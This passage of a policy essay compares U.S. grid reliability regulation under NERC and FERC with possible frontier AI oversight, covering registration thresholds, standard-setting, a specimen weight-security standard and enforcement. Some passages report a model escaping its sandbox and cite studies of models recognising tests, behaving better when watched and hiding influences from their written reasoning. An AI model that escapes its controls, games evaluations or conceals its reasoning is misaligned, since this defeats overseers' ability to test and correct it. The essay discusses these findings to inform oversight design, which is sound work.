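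Congress could still take up other bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs. The FRONTIER Act had grown out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the earlier draft carried civil penalties of $1 million per violation, and that industry had objected to its auditing and data-sharing requirements. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline, and Beyer said its sponsors were seeking advice on the text. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

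## Deciding who must comply

Section 215 applies to every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system. Taken literally, "user" could include any customer whose electricity arrives over high-voltage lines, which is far more people than NERC could audit. NERC narrows this group by deciding which equipment matters to the wider network and listing the companies responsible for it.

### Voltage, size and function

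NERC's equipment test uses its definition of the "bulk electric system," which starts with transmission equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more and generators connected at that level. The definition generally excludes a line that leaves the network at a single point and only delivers power to customers, even if it runs above 100 kV. It also covers generators of any size that operators would use to restart the grid after a total blackout. If the definition produces an unreasonable result for a particular piece of equipment, the owner can apply to NERC for an individual exception.

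Generators also face size cut-offs. Compute Law Blog's *NERC grid reliability rules for large AI data centers* (2026) gives them as 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, close to a megawatt for most generators) for a single unit, or 75 MVA for a group. The cut-offs are crude, since a 19-MVA generator is hardly safer than a 21-MVA one. But an owner can read a generator's capacity on its nameplate and know years in advance whether the rules will apply.

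Companies that own or run such equipment go on NERC's compliance registry, which lists them by function, such as transmission owner, generator operator or balancing authority (the body that keeps supply and demand equal in an area). A large utility may be registered for several functions and a wind farm's owner for only one. Each reliability standard names the functions it applies to, so the wind farm's owner does not have to plan the transmission network. PJM (2026), the grid operator for 13 mostly eastern states and Washington, D.C., posted a presentation for its members explaining that the registry rules define "what" and "who", and the standards define "how".

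NERC has already changed its registration criteria once to cover new technology. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect through power electronics called inverters, and many are too small or connect at too low a voltage to meet the usual test. NERC extended registration to those of at least 20 MVA connected at 60 kV or higher. Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs* covers the standards they would have to meet first. NERC could make this change without a new statute because Congress's definition of the bulk power system includes no voltage threshold.

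### Reliability duties without price regulation

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) reliability regulations expressly include the entities described in section 201(f) of the Federal Power Act. These are mainly utilities owned by federal, state or city governments, and many rural electric cooperatives. FERC does not set their rates as it does for investor-owned utilities. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation whose own board sets its prices, must obey the same reliability standards as a neighboring private company. It must also register, supply information and pay its share of NERC's costs.

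Section 215 gives FERC authority over these bodies only to approve reliability standards and enforce compliance. Under the Federal Power Act, complying with a reliability order does not bring a company under FERC's control for other purposes. Congress needed this arrangement because a badly run city utility can start a cascading failure as easily as a private one.

Congress could likewise require a frontier AI developer to secure its models and report safety incidents without declaring it a public utility, approving its prices or obliging it to serve every customer. Price controls would take a separate act of Congress, though a company may still fear that they would follow.

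### Data centers as grid users

Grid reliability rules are moving towards covering AI companies, but only as buyers of electricity. On July 10, 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a transmission line in Virginia and disturbed the voltage. About 60 data centers disconnected to protect their chips and cooling systems, which removed roughly 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand. The grid survived, but a sudden loss of demand is dangerous because voltage and frequency rise, and other equipment may disconnect to protect itself. Training AI models creates a second problem. Behr reported that a large site's demand can drop by 300 MW within moments when one phase of the work ends, then jump back.

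A bigger loss followed on July 22, 2026. After a routine fault on a 230-kV line in northern Virginia, demand across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. PJM called it the largest such event in its history, according to Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). PJM rebalanced its system in nine minutes, within NERC's 30-minute limit, and found no significant effect on reliability. The evidence so far is of near misses, but the amount of demand lost more than doubled in two years.

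NERC first used alerts, which do not carry fines, to ask companies to act. Replies to one in September 2025 showed that grid companies mostly lacked adequate methods for handling the risk. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind, listing seven actions, including building computer models of data centers' electrical behaviour, studying how much sudden loss the grid could absorb, and installing fault recorders. Grid companies had until August 3 to answer 33 questions about their progress. NERC addressed the alert to grid companies because most data centers were not on its registry. A transmission planner could ask a data center for its settings, but the alert did not require the data center to reply.

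To close that gap, NERC proposed adding data centers to the registry, which also required no new law. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that registration had historically followed ownership of generators or transmission lines, but that a data center is plainly a "user" of the system (IFP, 2026). The utilities' main trade association wanted data centers to face requirements similar to those for generators. The Data Center Coalition, which represents the largest technology companies, would not say in March whether it supported mandatory standards.

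NERC's April draft would have covered sites with at least 20 MW of connected load at 60 kV or higher, including at least 1 MW of computing equipment. After comments, NERC (2026) published a revision on August 19 that split the new category into Computational Load Owners and Computational Load Operators. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, gives the new cut-offs as 50 MW and 100 kV.

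The higher cut-off may exclude some of the sites that caused the problem. In the 2024 event, 60 data centers lost about 1,500 MW, an average of 25 MW each, which is half the new minimum. Some sites were surely larger, and the new definition can treat several buildings as one site, so the average doesn't show how many would be excluded. Still, a cut-off for individual sites is a poor way to address the danger of many small sites reacting to the same disturbance in the same way.

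The three draft standards deal mostly with information and coordination. CLO-001 covers studies before connection and requires owners to supply modelling data and update it at least every 13 months. CLO-002 requires data centers to share operating data, keep a working line of communication with grid operators and follow their instructions. CLO-003 requires equipment that records disturbances and a process for coordinating protective settings. None of them requires data centers to stay connected through a brief voltage dip, which engineers call ride-through. The July event happened because data centers disconnected too readily, so these first standards would help operators predict another such event but would not directly prevent it. NERC's working group has begun a separate proposal on ride-through, and PJM has considered its own rules.

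FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on July 16, ordered NERC to file the first standards and registry changes by December 31 and a plan for the next round by March 1, 2027. NERC had already promised the December date, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. By mid-October the drafts had passed NERC's final industry vote, but *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. On December 2, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM had submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. In early December, NERC's new rules were close to becoming law but did not yet bind any data center.

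All these rules concern electrical behaviour, not model safety. CLO-001 would make an owner disclose the expected uses of its computing equipment, but only because training and everyday use draw power differently. The duties fall on whoever owns or operates the site, so the registered entity may not be an AI developer, and a developer that rents all its computing might have no duties.

### The Institute for Progress's security proposal

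The Institute for Progress also wants binding security rules for data centers. A data center's software can switch gigawatts in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminium smelter changes its power use slowly enough for operators to respond. An intruder who controlled that software could repeatedly start and stop large jobs to destabilize the grid. The institute argues that AI is enabling more people to carry out such attacks. In one British test, a model had to complete seven steps to disrupt a simulated power plant's cooling tower. As of March 2026 the best model averaged 1.4 steps, but by May a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all seven in three of ten attempts.

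IFP proposed a bargain in which FERC would offer faster grid connections to data centers that agreed to reduce their power use when asked. In return, those data centers would have to separate their control systems from their ordinary networks, restrict remote access, report cyber incidents that could affect their demand, and submit to outside checks. FERC would also order NERC to write permanent security standards for all registered data centers. The institute wanted interim rules because NERC's existing security guideline is voluntary, and it did not expect enforceable duties before 2028. (ERCOT has since told companies to prepare for the first standards from 2027.)

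The argument about speed is persuasive because the accidental events in Virginia have shown how fast demand can disappear. The evidence for deliberate attacks is weaker, since the simulated target was a power plant and a real operator might notice an intruder. The bargain would also not cover any data center willing to wait in the ordinary queue. The permanent standards would cover those sites, but FERC's July order did not mention security and the three drafts do not address it. Meier reported in August that NERC's working group was passing a security proposal to another committee.

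### Compute, benchmarks and spending

Frontier AI has no equivalent of voltage, a stable physical quantity that roughly indicates how much damage a failure could do. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, also uses 10^26 operations but applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

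Compute has a major advantage over the alternatives because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A regulator can then impose duties while a model is still inside the company, where some of the worst incidents have happened. The threshold of 10^26 operations has little scientific support. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) found no research showing that models above it were especially likely to be catastrophic. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

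Newer training methods have made training compute a rougher measure of capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and such models do better when they reason for longer. That reasoning uses compute after training, which the threshold ignores. A company can also run hundreds of small models together, much as 60 modest data centers together disturbed the grid in Virginia.

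Even counting the operations involves choices. Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, and a law would have to say whether the compute spent on that writing counts. It would also have to say how to count training runs that fail and restart, and how to treat any future models that keep learning while people use them. Two states with the same 10^26 rule could disagree about whether it covers a particular model.

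Hassabis would use benchmark scores to decide which models his proposed standards body tests. Benchmarks measure a model's abilities, which are what regulators care about, and the rule would catch a small model that performs like a large one. But a model can't be scored until it is at least partly trained. The rule would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to run the tests.

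Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies, as American law often does with banks and insurers. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulation would then apply to everything risky that a company does, including how it guards its research secrets and vets its staff. Regulators would also not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

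I don't think this test would be simple to apply. The sample definition covers work on models meant to approach or exceed human abilities across many kinds of task, so a large technology company would have to separate spending on that work from the rest of its research budget. Disputes over who must comply would shift from engineers to accountants, who have more experience with such disputes.

A worked example shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on advanced AI and has one compact reasoning model. The model has 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard estimate of the compute for initial training is six operations per parameter per token:

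6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

If later training makes up a fifth of the total, the total rises to about 1.1 × 10^25. That is roughly a ninth of the 10^26 threshold, so a compute rule does not cover the company. The $1 billion rule does cover it because of its spending. A benchmark rule covers it only if the model scores above the cut-off.

Suppose that two years later a start-up copies the method and reaches the same score with a budget of $200 million. The compute and spending rules would not cover it, so only a benchmark rule could. But leading models may score far higher by then, and if the regulator had raised its cut-off to keep up with them, the benchmark rule would not cover the start-up either. The right cut-off depends on whether the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models or any model above a fixed level of danger.

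Each rule needs a different kind of maintenance. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will cover more ordinary models while still missing efficient ones. Benchmarks also become outdated, so a regulator would have to replace the tests as well as the cut-off. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending rule to need fewer changes, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right for large developers, but a spending rule offers no protection once a dangerous ability becomes cheap to develop.

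The grid's approach suggests combining the tests. A statute could cover frontier developers in general terms and let a regulator keep a registry, normally adding developers based on their spending or compute. The regulator could also add a small developer if testing showed that its model was unusually dangerous, just as NERC includes a small generator needed to restart the grid. The regulator would need to publish criteria for these additions and allow appeals, or companies could not know in advance whether the law applied to them.

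### Open-weight and foreign models

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can meet the same duties as any other developer before release, such as testing the model and securing its systems. After release, it cannot monitor every user or withdraw the copies. Someone may also remove the model's safeguards by training it further, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A rule that covers only the original developer would not apply to that person, and a rule based on a compute or spending threshold probably would not either.

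Registering companies by function would help determine who must comply. An AI registry could list those that train models, those that modify them and those that host them for customers, with separate duties for each. A large cloud company offering someone else's open-weight model would then have to monitor for misuse and report incidents, even though it did not train the model. People running a model on their own machines would not be registered.

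The same approach would reach some foreign models. Canada has reason to cooperate with NERC because it shares a grid with the United States, but the United States can't count on the same help from China. Congress could set conditions for foreign developers that sell to Americans and for American companies that host their models. If a developer with no American business posted its model's weights online, a regulator would have nobody to fine. A spending threshold would be especially hard to apply abroad, where American officials may be unable to inspect developers' accounts.

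These gaps matter more if the models outside the boundary are nearly as capable as those within it. IFP estimated that open-weight and Chinese models were only a few months behind the frontier on average. It also cited the security firm AISLE, which showed that small open models could find many of the software flaws Anthropic had highlighted when it announced Mythos. But AISLE first isolated the relevant code for the models, and finding that code can be much of the work.

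Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the spread of dangerous models far beyond the leading companies. Restrictions on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation from other governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

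## Writing a standard that can be enforced

A company on NERC's registry must obey the text of every standard that applies to it, so the wording determines what an auditor can prove. In Order No. 672, FERC said a proposed standard should have a specific reliability goal, be based on sound engineering and lessons from real incidents, make clear who must do what, and contain an objective measure of compliance. A rule that told power companies to "operate safely" or AI developers to build safe models would fail, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company had broken it.

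### From request to effective date

The cybersecurity standard CIP-015 requires power companies to monitor traffic inside their control networks so they can spot an intruder who has got past the outer defences. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), a set of board papers, gives the history of the standard's second version.

FERC approved the first version on June 26, 2025, but found that it did not cover the systems that manage logins and door locks if they sat outside the protected part of the network. An attacker could use one of those systems to get in. FERC ordered NERC to extend the standard to these systems and submit the new version by September 1, 2026.

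Anyone directly affected by the grid's reliability may start a project by submitting a standard authorization request. NERC's standards committee, which has two elected members from each voting group, decides whether to accept the request. It also appoints a drafting team, usually volunteers from the power industry. The committee accepted the request for CIP-015-2 on July 16, 2025. NERC had to ask FERC what "CIP-networked environment" meant in FERC's order. FERC replied on August 21, eight weeks after the order, that the phrase covered only traffic among the security systems in question.

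NERC must post the first draft of a standard for public comment for at least 45 days, though later drafts can have shorter periods. To pass, a standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote, and at least three-quarters of the ballot pool must take part. Companies commented and voted on CIP-015-2 between December 1 and January 16, and it received 84%. A drafting team can skip the final ballot if a draft has 85% and the team plans no further changes. CIP-015-2 was just below that threshold, so it went to a final ballot, which closed on March 5, 2026, with 87% in favour.

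NERC's staff then asked the board of trustees to adopt the standard on June 17. The board can adopt or reject a draft but cannot alter it. After adoption, NERC files the standard with FERC, which approves or remands it. An implementation plan gives companies time to prepare, and FERC's approval order sets the date the standard becomes enforceable.

NERC can complete a standard in as little as four months, according to FERC, but usually needs a year or more. CIP-015-2 took eleven months to get from an accepted request to the board, even though the change was narrow and most voters supported it from the start. EOP-004-5, which would make companies report sudden losses of solar and wind generation, took 37 months. It received 32% approval in its first ballot in 2023 and 91% in its second, which closed in January 2026.

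### Voting by segment

The voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, grid operators, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) gives each segment equal weight and requires that no single interest be able to defeat a proposal.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) shows the effect with an invented ballot. The voters cast 346 votes in favour and 116 against, or 75% support. But NERC first works out the share in favour within each segment. Transmission owners vote 200 to 40, which gives 0.833, grid operators vote 8 to 2, which gives 0.8, and generators vote 7 to 10, which gives 0.412. Two segments cast no votes either way and drop out. The fractions for the other eight add up to 5.491:

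5.491 ÷ 8 = 0.686

The standard narrowly passes. If two of the ten grid operators had voted the other way, the result would have been 0.661 and the standard would have failed. Among transmission owners, 38 would have had to switch their votes to have the same effect.

An AI standards body could use this method to limit the power of the largest developers. Suppose it had six segments: one for all the frontier developers and one each for cloud companies, business customers, security researchers, public-interest groups and government bodies. If every developer voted no and everyone else voted yes, the standard would still pass with 83%.

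That works only if the other segments have enough voters. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper by a task force on reforming the process, reported that the number of registered voters fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024. Four of the ten segments had never reached their full weight, and the two for electricity users were chronically short of members. Public-interest groups would probably have the same trouble finding people with the time and expertise to vote on AI standards.

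### When the industry votes no

Industry voters can reject a standard even when FERC has ordered NERC to produce one. If they do, Section 321 of NERC's Rules of Procedure lets the board return the draft with instructions, hold a technical conference, or have someone prepare a version that satisfies FERC. The board had this power for more than a decade before using it twice in 2024, once for a standard on the ability of solar plants and similar generators to stay connected through disturbances and once for a standard on cold weather. Since late 2023 the board has also been able to order work on a new standard on its own initiative.

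An AI regime would need the same backstop from the start. Without it, a vote meant to draw on the industry's expertise would let the industry veto any rule it disliked.

NERC has had less success speeding up its ordinary process. Its 2023 reforms introduced shorter comment periods for later drafts and the option to skip the final ballot, but NERC found only modest time savings. One part of the reforms backfired, because requests that technical experts had already reviewed went through the longer form of public comment more often than before.

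The board set up the task force in February 2025 and accepted its recommendations a year later. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the main ones: ranking projects twice a year, keeping pools of experts on call, simplifying the ballots and creating a faster track for urgent work. Draft rules published in May 2026 would also abolish the standards committee, merge some segments, and use ballots to confirm agreement at the end of a project. NERC is exploring whether AI could write the first draft of a standard. It plans to put the new rules to its board in spring 2027, more than two years after the board set up the task force, and FERC must then approve them.

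The data center standards show that NERC can move faster when it has to. It opened the project on March 16, 2026, and the drafts had passed the industry vote by mid-October, under the old rules. The team worked to a fixed deadline and left the hardest technical questions for later. An AI oversight body could do both without designing a new voting system.

### FAC-003 and a measurable distance

FAC-003 deals with the best-known cause of the 2003 blackout, trees touching power lines. It covers lines of 200 kilovolts (kV) and above, and some lower-voltage lines that matter to the wider network. Its central requirement is a minimum clearance between the wire and any vegetation. The distance depends on the line's voltage and altitude. For a 345-kV line, the kind FirstEnergy lost in 2003, it is about 4.3 feet near sea level.

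An inspector can measure the gap, and the result doesn't depend on what the company intended or how good its paperwork is. The company must maintain the gap whenever the line operates within its rating. Its crews must therefore cut vegetation back further than the minimum, to allow for sagging wires, wind and growth before their next visit. The company decides how they do this.

The standard also defines how serious a breach is. If a branch comes inside the minimum distance without causing an outage, the violation is normally "high" severity. If the branch grows into the line and causes a sustained outage, the violation is "severe". Some duties are procedural, such as inspecting every covered line at least once each calendar year. Natural disasters can excuse a company from the clearance rule.

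Measurable rules can still be wrong. NERC lengthened many of the clearance distances after laboratory tests showed that electricity could jump larger gaps than NERC's formula predicted. Because the original rule gave a number, engineers could test it and replace it with a better one.

### CIP and a documented process

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards regulate what companies do to protect themselves, because inspectors cannot measure how close a hacker is to breaking into a control room. NERC's *United States Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement* listed 96 enforceable standards in September 2025, including 12 CIP standards.

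A company first sorts its computer systems by the harm that their failure or misuse could do to the grid, and stricter rules apply to the higher categories. Many of these rules require the company to follow a documented process with specified steps. CIP-007, for example, requires it to check for security updates at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant update or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. Under CIP-004, it must remove a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours.

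These rules contain many numbers. An auditor can compare the date of an update with the date someone reviewed it, and can cite the company if the record is missing. But the numbers measure what the company does, not how hard its systems are to break into. A company could meet every deadline and still be hacked through a weakness that no software maker had discovered.

Companies can also follow the rules and still fall short of good practice when the rules have gaps. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, cites a 2019 federal review which found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully address the practices recommended by a leading standards organization. The study compares security rules in several industries, including electricity, chemicals, nuclear power and health care. Security specialists told the researchers that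 detailed rules are easier to understand but can turn security into a "check-the-box" exercise. Rules based on results allow more flexibility. For instance, an open university campus that stores chemicals may need better locks on one building but would gain little from a fence around the grounds. With such rules, however, somebody has to judge whether each company's solution is good enough.

### The limits on capacity, adequacy and safety

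FAC-003 and the CIP standards serve a narrow purpose. The U.S. Code's definition of a reliability standard excludes any requirement "to construct new transmission capacity or generation capacity". A later clause bars NERC and FERC from setting "standards for adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services".

Adequacy means having enough power plants and lines to meet demand. NERC must assess it periodically and can warn that a region is running short. Safety includes protecting workers and the public from electric shocks and fires. States keep their authority over both adequacy and safety.

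California's 2018 Camp Fire shows how much the exclusion leaves out. The fire started when a worn metal hook broke on a 115-kV transmission line, and it killed 85 people. FAC-003 regulates vegetation, so it did not cover the hook, and the failure did not threaten to black out the western grid. Under Section 215, the deadliest accident caused by an American power line in decades was therefore mainly the state's responsibility.

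Calling the grid regime a template for AI safety is therefore misleading, because a bill that copied Section 215 and replaced "electric facilities" with "AI models" would forbid the standards its sponsors wanted. Designers can instead borrow the method of turning expert practice into duties that an auditor can check, with a federal agency approving the text.

The exclusion also helps explain why the method works for the grid. Congress gave NERC the narrow task of keeping the network stable, and engineers can define and simulate instability. A mandate to make electricity safe in every respect would have produced vaguer standards. An AI law would benefit from similarly specific goals, such as preventing the theft of a model or its escape from a closed test environment.

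### A specimen AI standard

A frontier model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Suppose an AI standards body issued a standard called WGT-001-1, following NERC's practice of giving each standard a subject code, a number and a version. Its purpose would be to keep an unreleased model under its developer's control, whether the threat is a thief or the model itself. It would bind all registered frontier developers and any cloud company that stores their weights.

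| Requirement | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1. List every complete copy of the weights and everyone who can read one. Remove a person's access within 24 hours after the need for it ends. | Every copy found in a search is on the list, and no removal is late | The list, access logs and staff records |
| R2. Limit the data leaving the machines that store the weights, so that copying the model would take at least 30 days. | Size of the weights divided by the fastest permitted rate | Network settings and a trial with dummy data |
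| R3. Complete a published set of tests before staff or AI agents use the model on the company's network. | Every test has a result dated before the first internal use | Test records and usage logs |
| R4. Do not use a model internally if it would try to evade its controls. | None that different auditors would apply in the same way | Test scores, samples of the model's activity and the developer's written argument |

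NERC also gives each requirement a risk factor, which reflects how much harm a violation could cause, and up to four severity levels, which reflect how badly a company missed the requirement. Both affect the fine. The levels for WGT-001-1 might look like this:

| | Lower | Moderate | High | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Access removed up to a day late | Up to a week late | More than a week late | A complete copy missing from the list |
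| R2 | Copying would take 20–30 days | 10–20 days | 3–10 days | Under 3 days |
| R3 | Tests done but recorded late | One test missing | Several tests missing | Internal use began with no tests |

R4 has no row because nobody could tell how far a developer had fallen short of it. The other figures are illustrative, and a drafting team would have to justify them with technical evidence.

R1 closely resembles existing CIP rules, and an auditor could check it now. R2 is the nearest equivalent to FAC-003's clearance distance. Take the compact model from the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters. If each one takes up two bytes of storage, the limit works out as follows:

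(100 × 10^9) × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes
200 gigabytes ÷ 30 days ≈ 77 kilobytes a second

An engineer can check whether the network enforces that speed. But a thief who compressed each parameter to a quarter of its size could finish in about a week, so the calculation should use the smallest version of the model that still works well. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive. It would also be awkward to apply once the model had customers, because every answer sends data out of the machine.

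Mitch and colleagues support this kind of limit because it gives defenders time to notice a theft and respond. They compared 126 measures for protecting model weights, from an earlier RAND report, with five sets of existing standards and guidance, and found that established security standards do not cover such a limit. The controls without detailed standards also included monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights and having the company's own team regularly try to steal them. R2 is measurable in principle, but engineers would need pilot projects before they could defend a particular number.

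An auditor could check R3 by comparing dates. R3 would have applied to the OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox, since the company was using it before release. It is much less certain that testing would have prevented the escape, because the model was responding to an unusual conflict between its instructions that the testers might not have thought to try.

### What the tests can't yet show

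To enforce R4, a regulator would need to use a limited set of tests to predict how a model will behave in untested situations. Three problems make that prediction unreliable.

Tests go out of date quickly. Between March and May 2026, the best models went from failing most steps of the British simulation of an attack on a power plant to sometimes completing all of it. A single round of public comment at NERC would have taken most of that time. Once models regularly complete a test, it cannot measure how much more dangerous the next model is. The list of tests in R3 should therefore be a separate document that the regulator can revise within weeks.

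Models can also recognize tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a tree's distance from a power line does not change because an inspector is coming. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from users. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be taking a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made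 them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

Auditors can learn only so much from reading a model's reasoning, because models don't always write down what influenced them. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions along with hints about the answers. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence on the answer.

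Developers have since replaced all of these models, but greater ability does not by itself make a model easier to test, and may help it work out when it is being tested. Testing is still useful because a bad result is good evidence of danger. But R4 would depend on good results, which are much weaker evidence of safety.

### Whether process rules can come first

Supporters of early regulation can reply that the CIP standards became binding without any agreed measure of how secure a power company is. NERC is following the same order with data centers, leaving the duty to stay connected through voltage dips for later. Process rules can also produce the evidence needed to write better rules. If developers had to keep comparable test records and logs of internal use, researchers could eventually learn which test results predict real incidents.

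This is a good argument for R1 to R3. A developer that doesn't know how many copies of its weights exist cannot protect them, and it would make little sense to leave that unregulated until someone can measure whether a model is safe. The RAND study's design for a mandatory regime is similar. It would start with detailed basic controls, then add requirements based on results for the riskiest models, including protection against theft by foreign governments.

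CIP-014, the grid's physical security standard, is a cautionary example. It requires transmission companies to identify and protect the substations whose loss in an attack could cause a cascading failure, but each company carries out its own risk assessment. After a rise in reports of attacks on substations, FERC ordered a review in December 2022, and NERC found that companies were making these assessments inconsistently. A company that finds no critical substations also has to repeat the assessment only every 60 months, instead of every 30.

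The revised version, CIP-014-4, would require companies to use a documented method with stated criteria and to repeat the assessment every 36 months. It received 12% approval in its first ballot in 2024, then 47%, 57% and, in May 2026, 79%. Some companies objected to the cost of more frequent assessments and outside checks. NERC was still holding the final ballot in June, three and a half years after FERC's order.

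AI developers' safety frameworks have the same weakness. If a developer chooses both the test and the score that counts as dangerous, it can follow its process perfectly, conclude that its models need few safeguards, and pass an audit. R3 avoids part of this problem by using a published set of tests, but the regulator would also have to decide which results require action.

There is also little proof that process rules improve security. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which of the regimes they studied protected companies best, because little information about the companies' security is public. They also warn that standards written too quickly may lock in methods before anyone knows which work best. Both points are reasons to be modest about what compliance with WGT-001-1 would prove, but they are weaker reasons to delay R1, which relies on security practices other industries have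 used for years.

FERC made CIP-015 binding while it was still incomplete and gave NERC a deadline for extending it. An AI regulator could similarly approve R1 and R3 immediately, require pilot projects to set the number in R2, and fund research on a usable measure for R4. Until that measure exists, a developer that passes its audit should not be able to advertise its model as certified safe.

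## Checking compliance and setting penalties

A 24-hour limit on removing a former employee's access changes behaviour only if somebody compares the staff records with the access logs. On the grid, six non-profit regional entities do most of this checking. Each covers part of the continent, monitoring power companies and proposing penalties under an agreement with NERC. One of them, the Midwest Reliability Organization, has a staff of more than 80 and oversees more than 260 companies across all or part of 16 states and two Canadian provinces, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. With the same number of staff, an AI regulator overseeing five frontier developers could assign 16 people to each.

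### How violations come to light

In a typical year, companies themselves find and report between two-thirds and four-fifths of the violations that NERC records.

The regional entities find most of the remaining violations. In an audit, they check a company's records against selected standards and interview its staff. Companies that run the grid in real time, such as transmission operators, face an audit at least every three years, and others face audits less often if they pose less risk. Between audits, a regional entity may spot-check a few requirements or order a company to certify in writing whether it complied. An investigation usually follows a blackout or a complaint. Companies can also face action solely for failing to hand over data. *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), from WECC, the regional entity for the western grid, records three such cases in the first part of 2026.

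FERC can also investigate violations, and focuses on those that caused harm, put the system at substantial risk or repeated an earlier offence. It audits the regional entities to check that they are independent and thorough, and it audits some power companies' cybersecurity directly. In fiscal 2025, most of those companies' procedures met the standards, though some possible violations remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025).

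Companies report their own violations partly because they get credit for it, and partly because an auditor may later find the same violations in their records. Self-reporting therefore depends on audits, even though audits uncover only a minority of violations.

Cybersecurity rules produce most of the cases. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reported that five cybersecurity (CIP) standards accounted for more than 800 violations that year. The most-reported engineering standard, on maintaining protective relays, accounted for 89. The CIP standards contain so many tasks with deadlines that a company has far more chances to miss one, so the gap does not prove that power companies are worse at cybersecurity than at engineering.

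Self-reporting suits rules with deadlines, such as a rule on access to model weights. It would work badly for dangerous abilities, because a developer that never tested for them would have nothing to report.

### One violation from discovery to penalty

Suppose a utility's crew finds a branch three feet from a 345-kV line, closer than the minimum clearance of about 4.3 feet. An engineer estimates from the tree's growth that the branch crossed the limit 20 days earlier. The branch has not caused an outage. The company cuts it back, reports the violation, and submits a mitigation plan with dates for extra patrols and a review of its trimming schedule. The regional entity later checks that the company did the work.

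The regional entity also classifies the violation. The clearance rule has a "high" risk factor, and a breach without an outage is normally of "high" severity too. These two ratings identify a range in the base penalty table of NERC's Sanction Guidelines, which originally looked like this:

| Risk factor | Lower severity | Moderate | High | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000–$3,000 | $2,000–$7,500 | $3,000–$15,000 | $5,000–$25,000 |
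| Medium | $2,000–$30,000 | $4,000–$100,000 | $6,000–$200,000 | $10,000–$335,000 |
| High | $4,000–$125,000 | $8,000–$300,000 | $12,000–$625,000 | $20,000–$1,000,000 |

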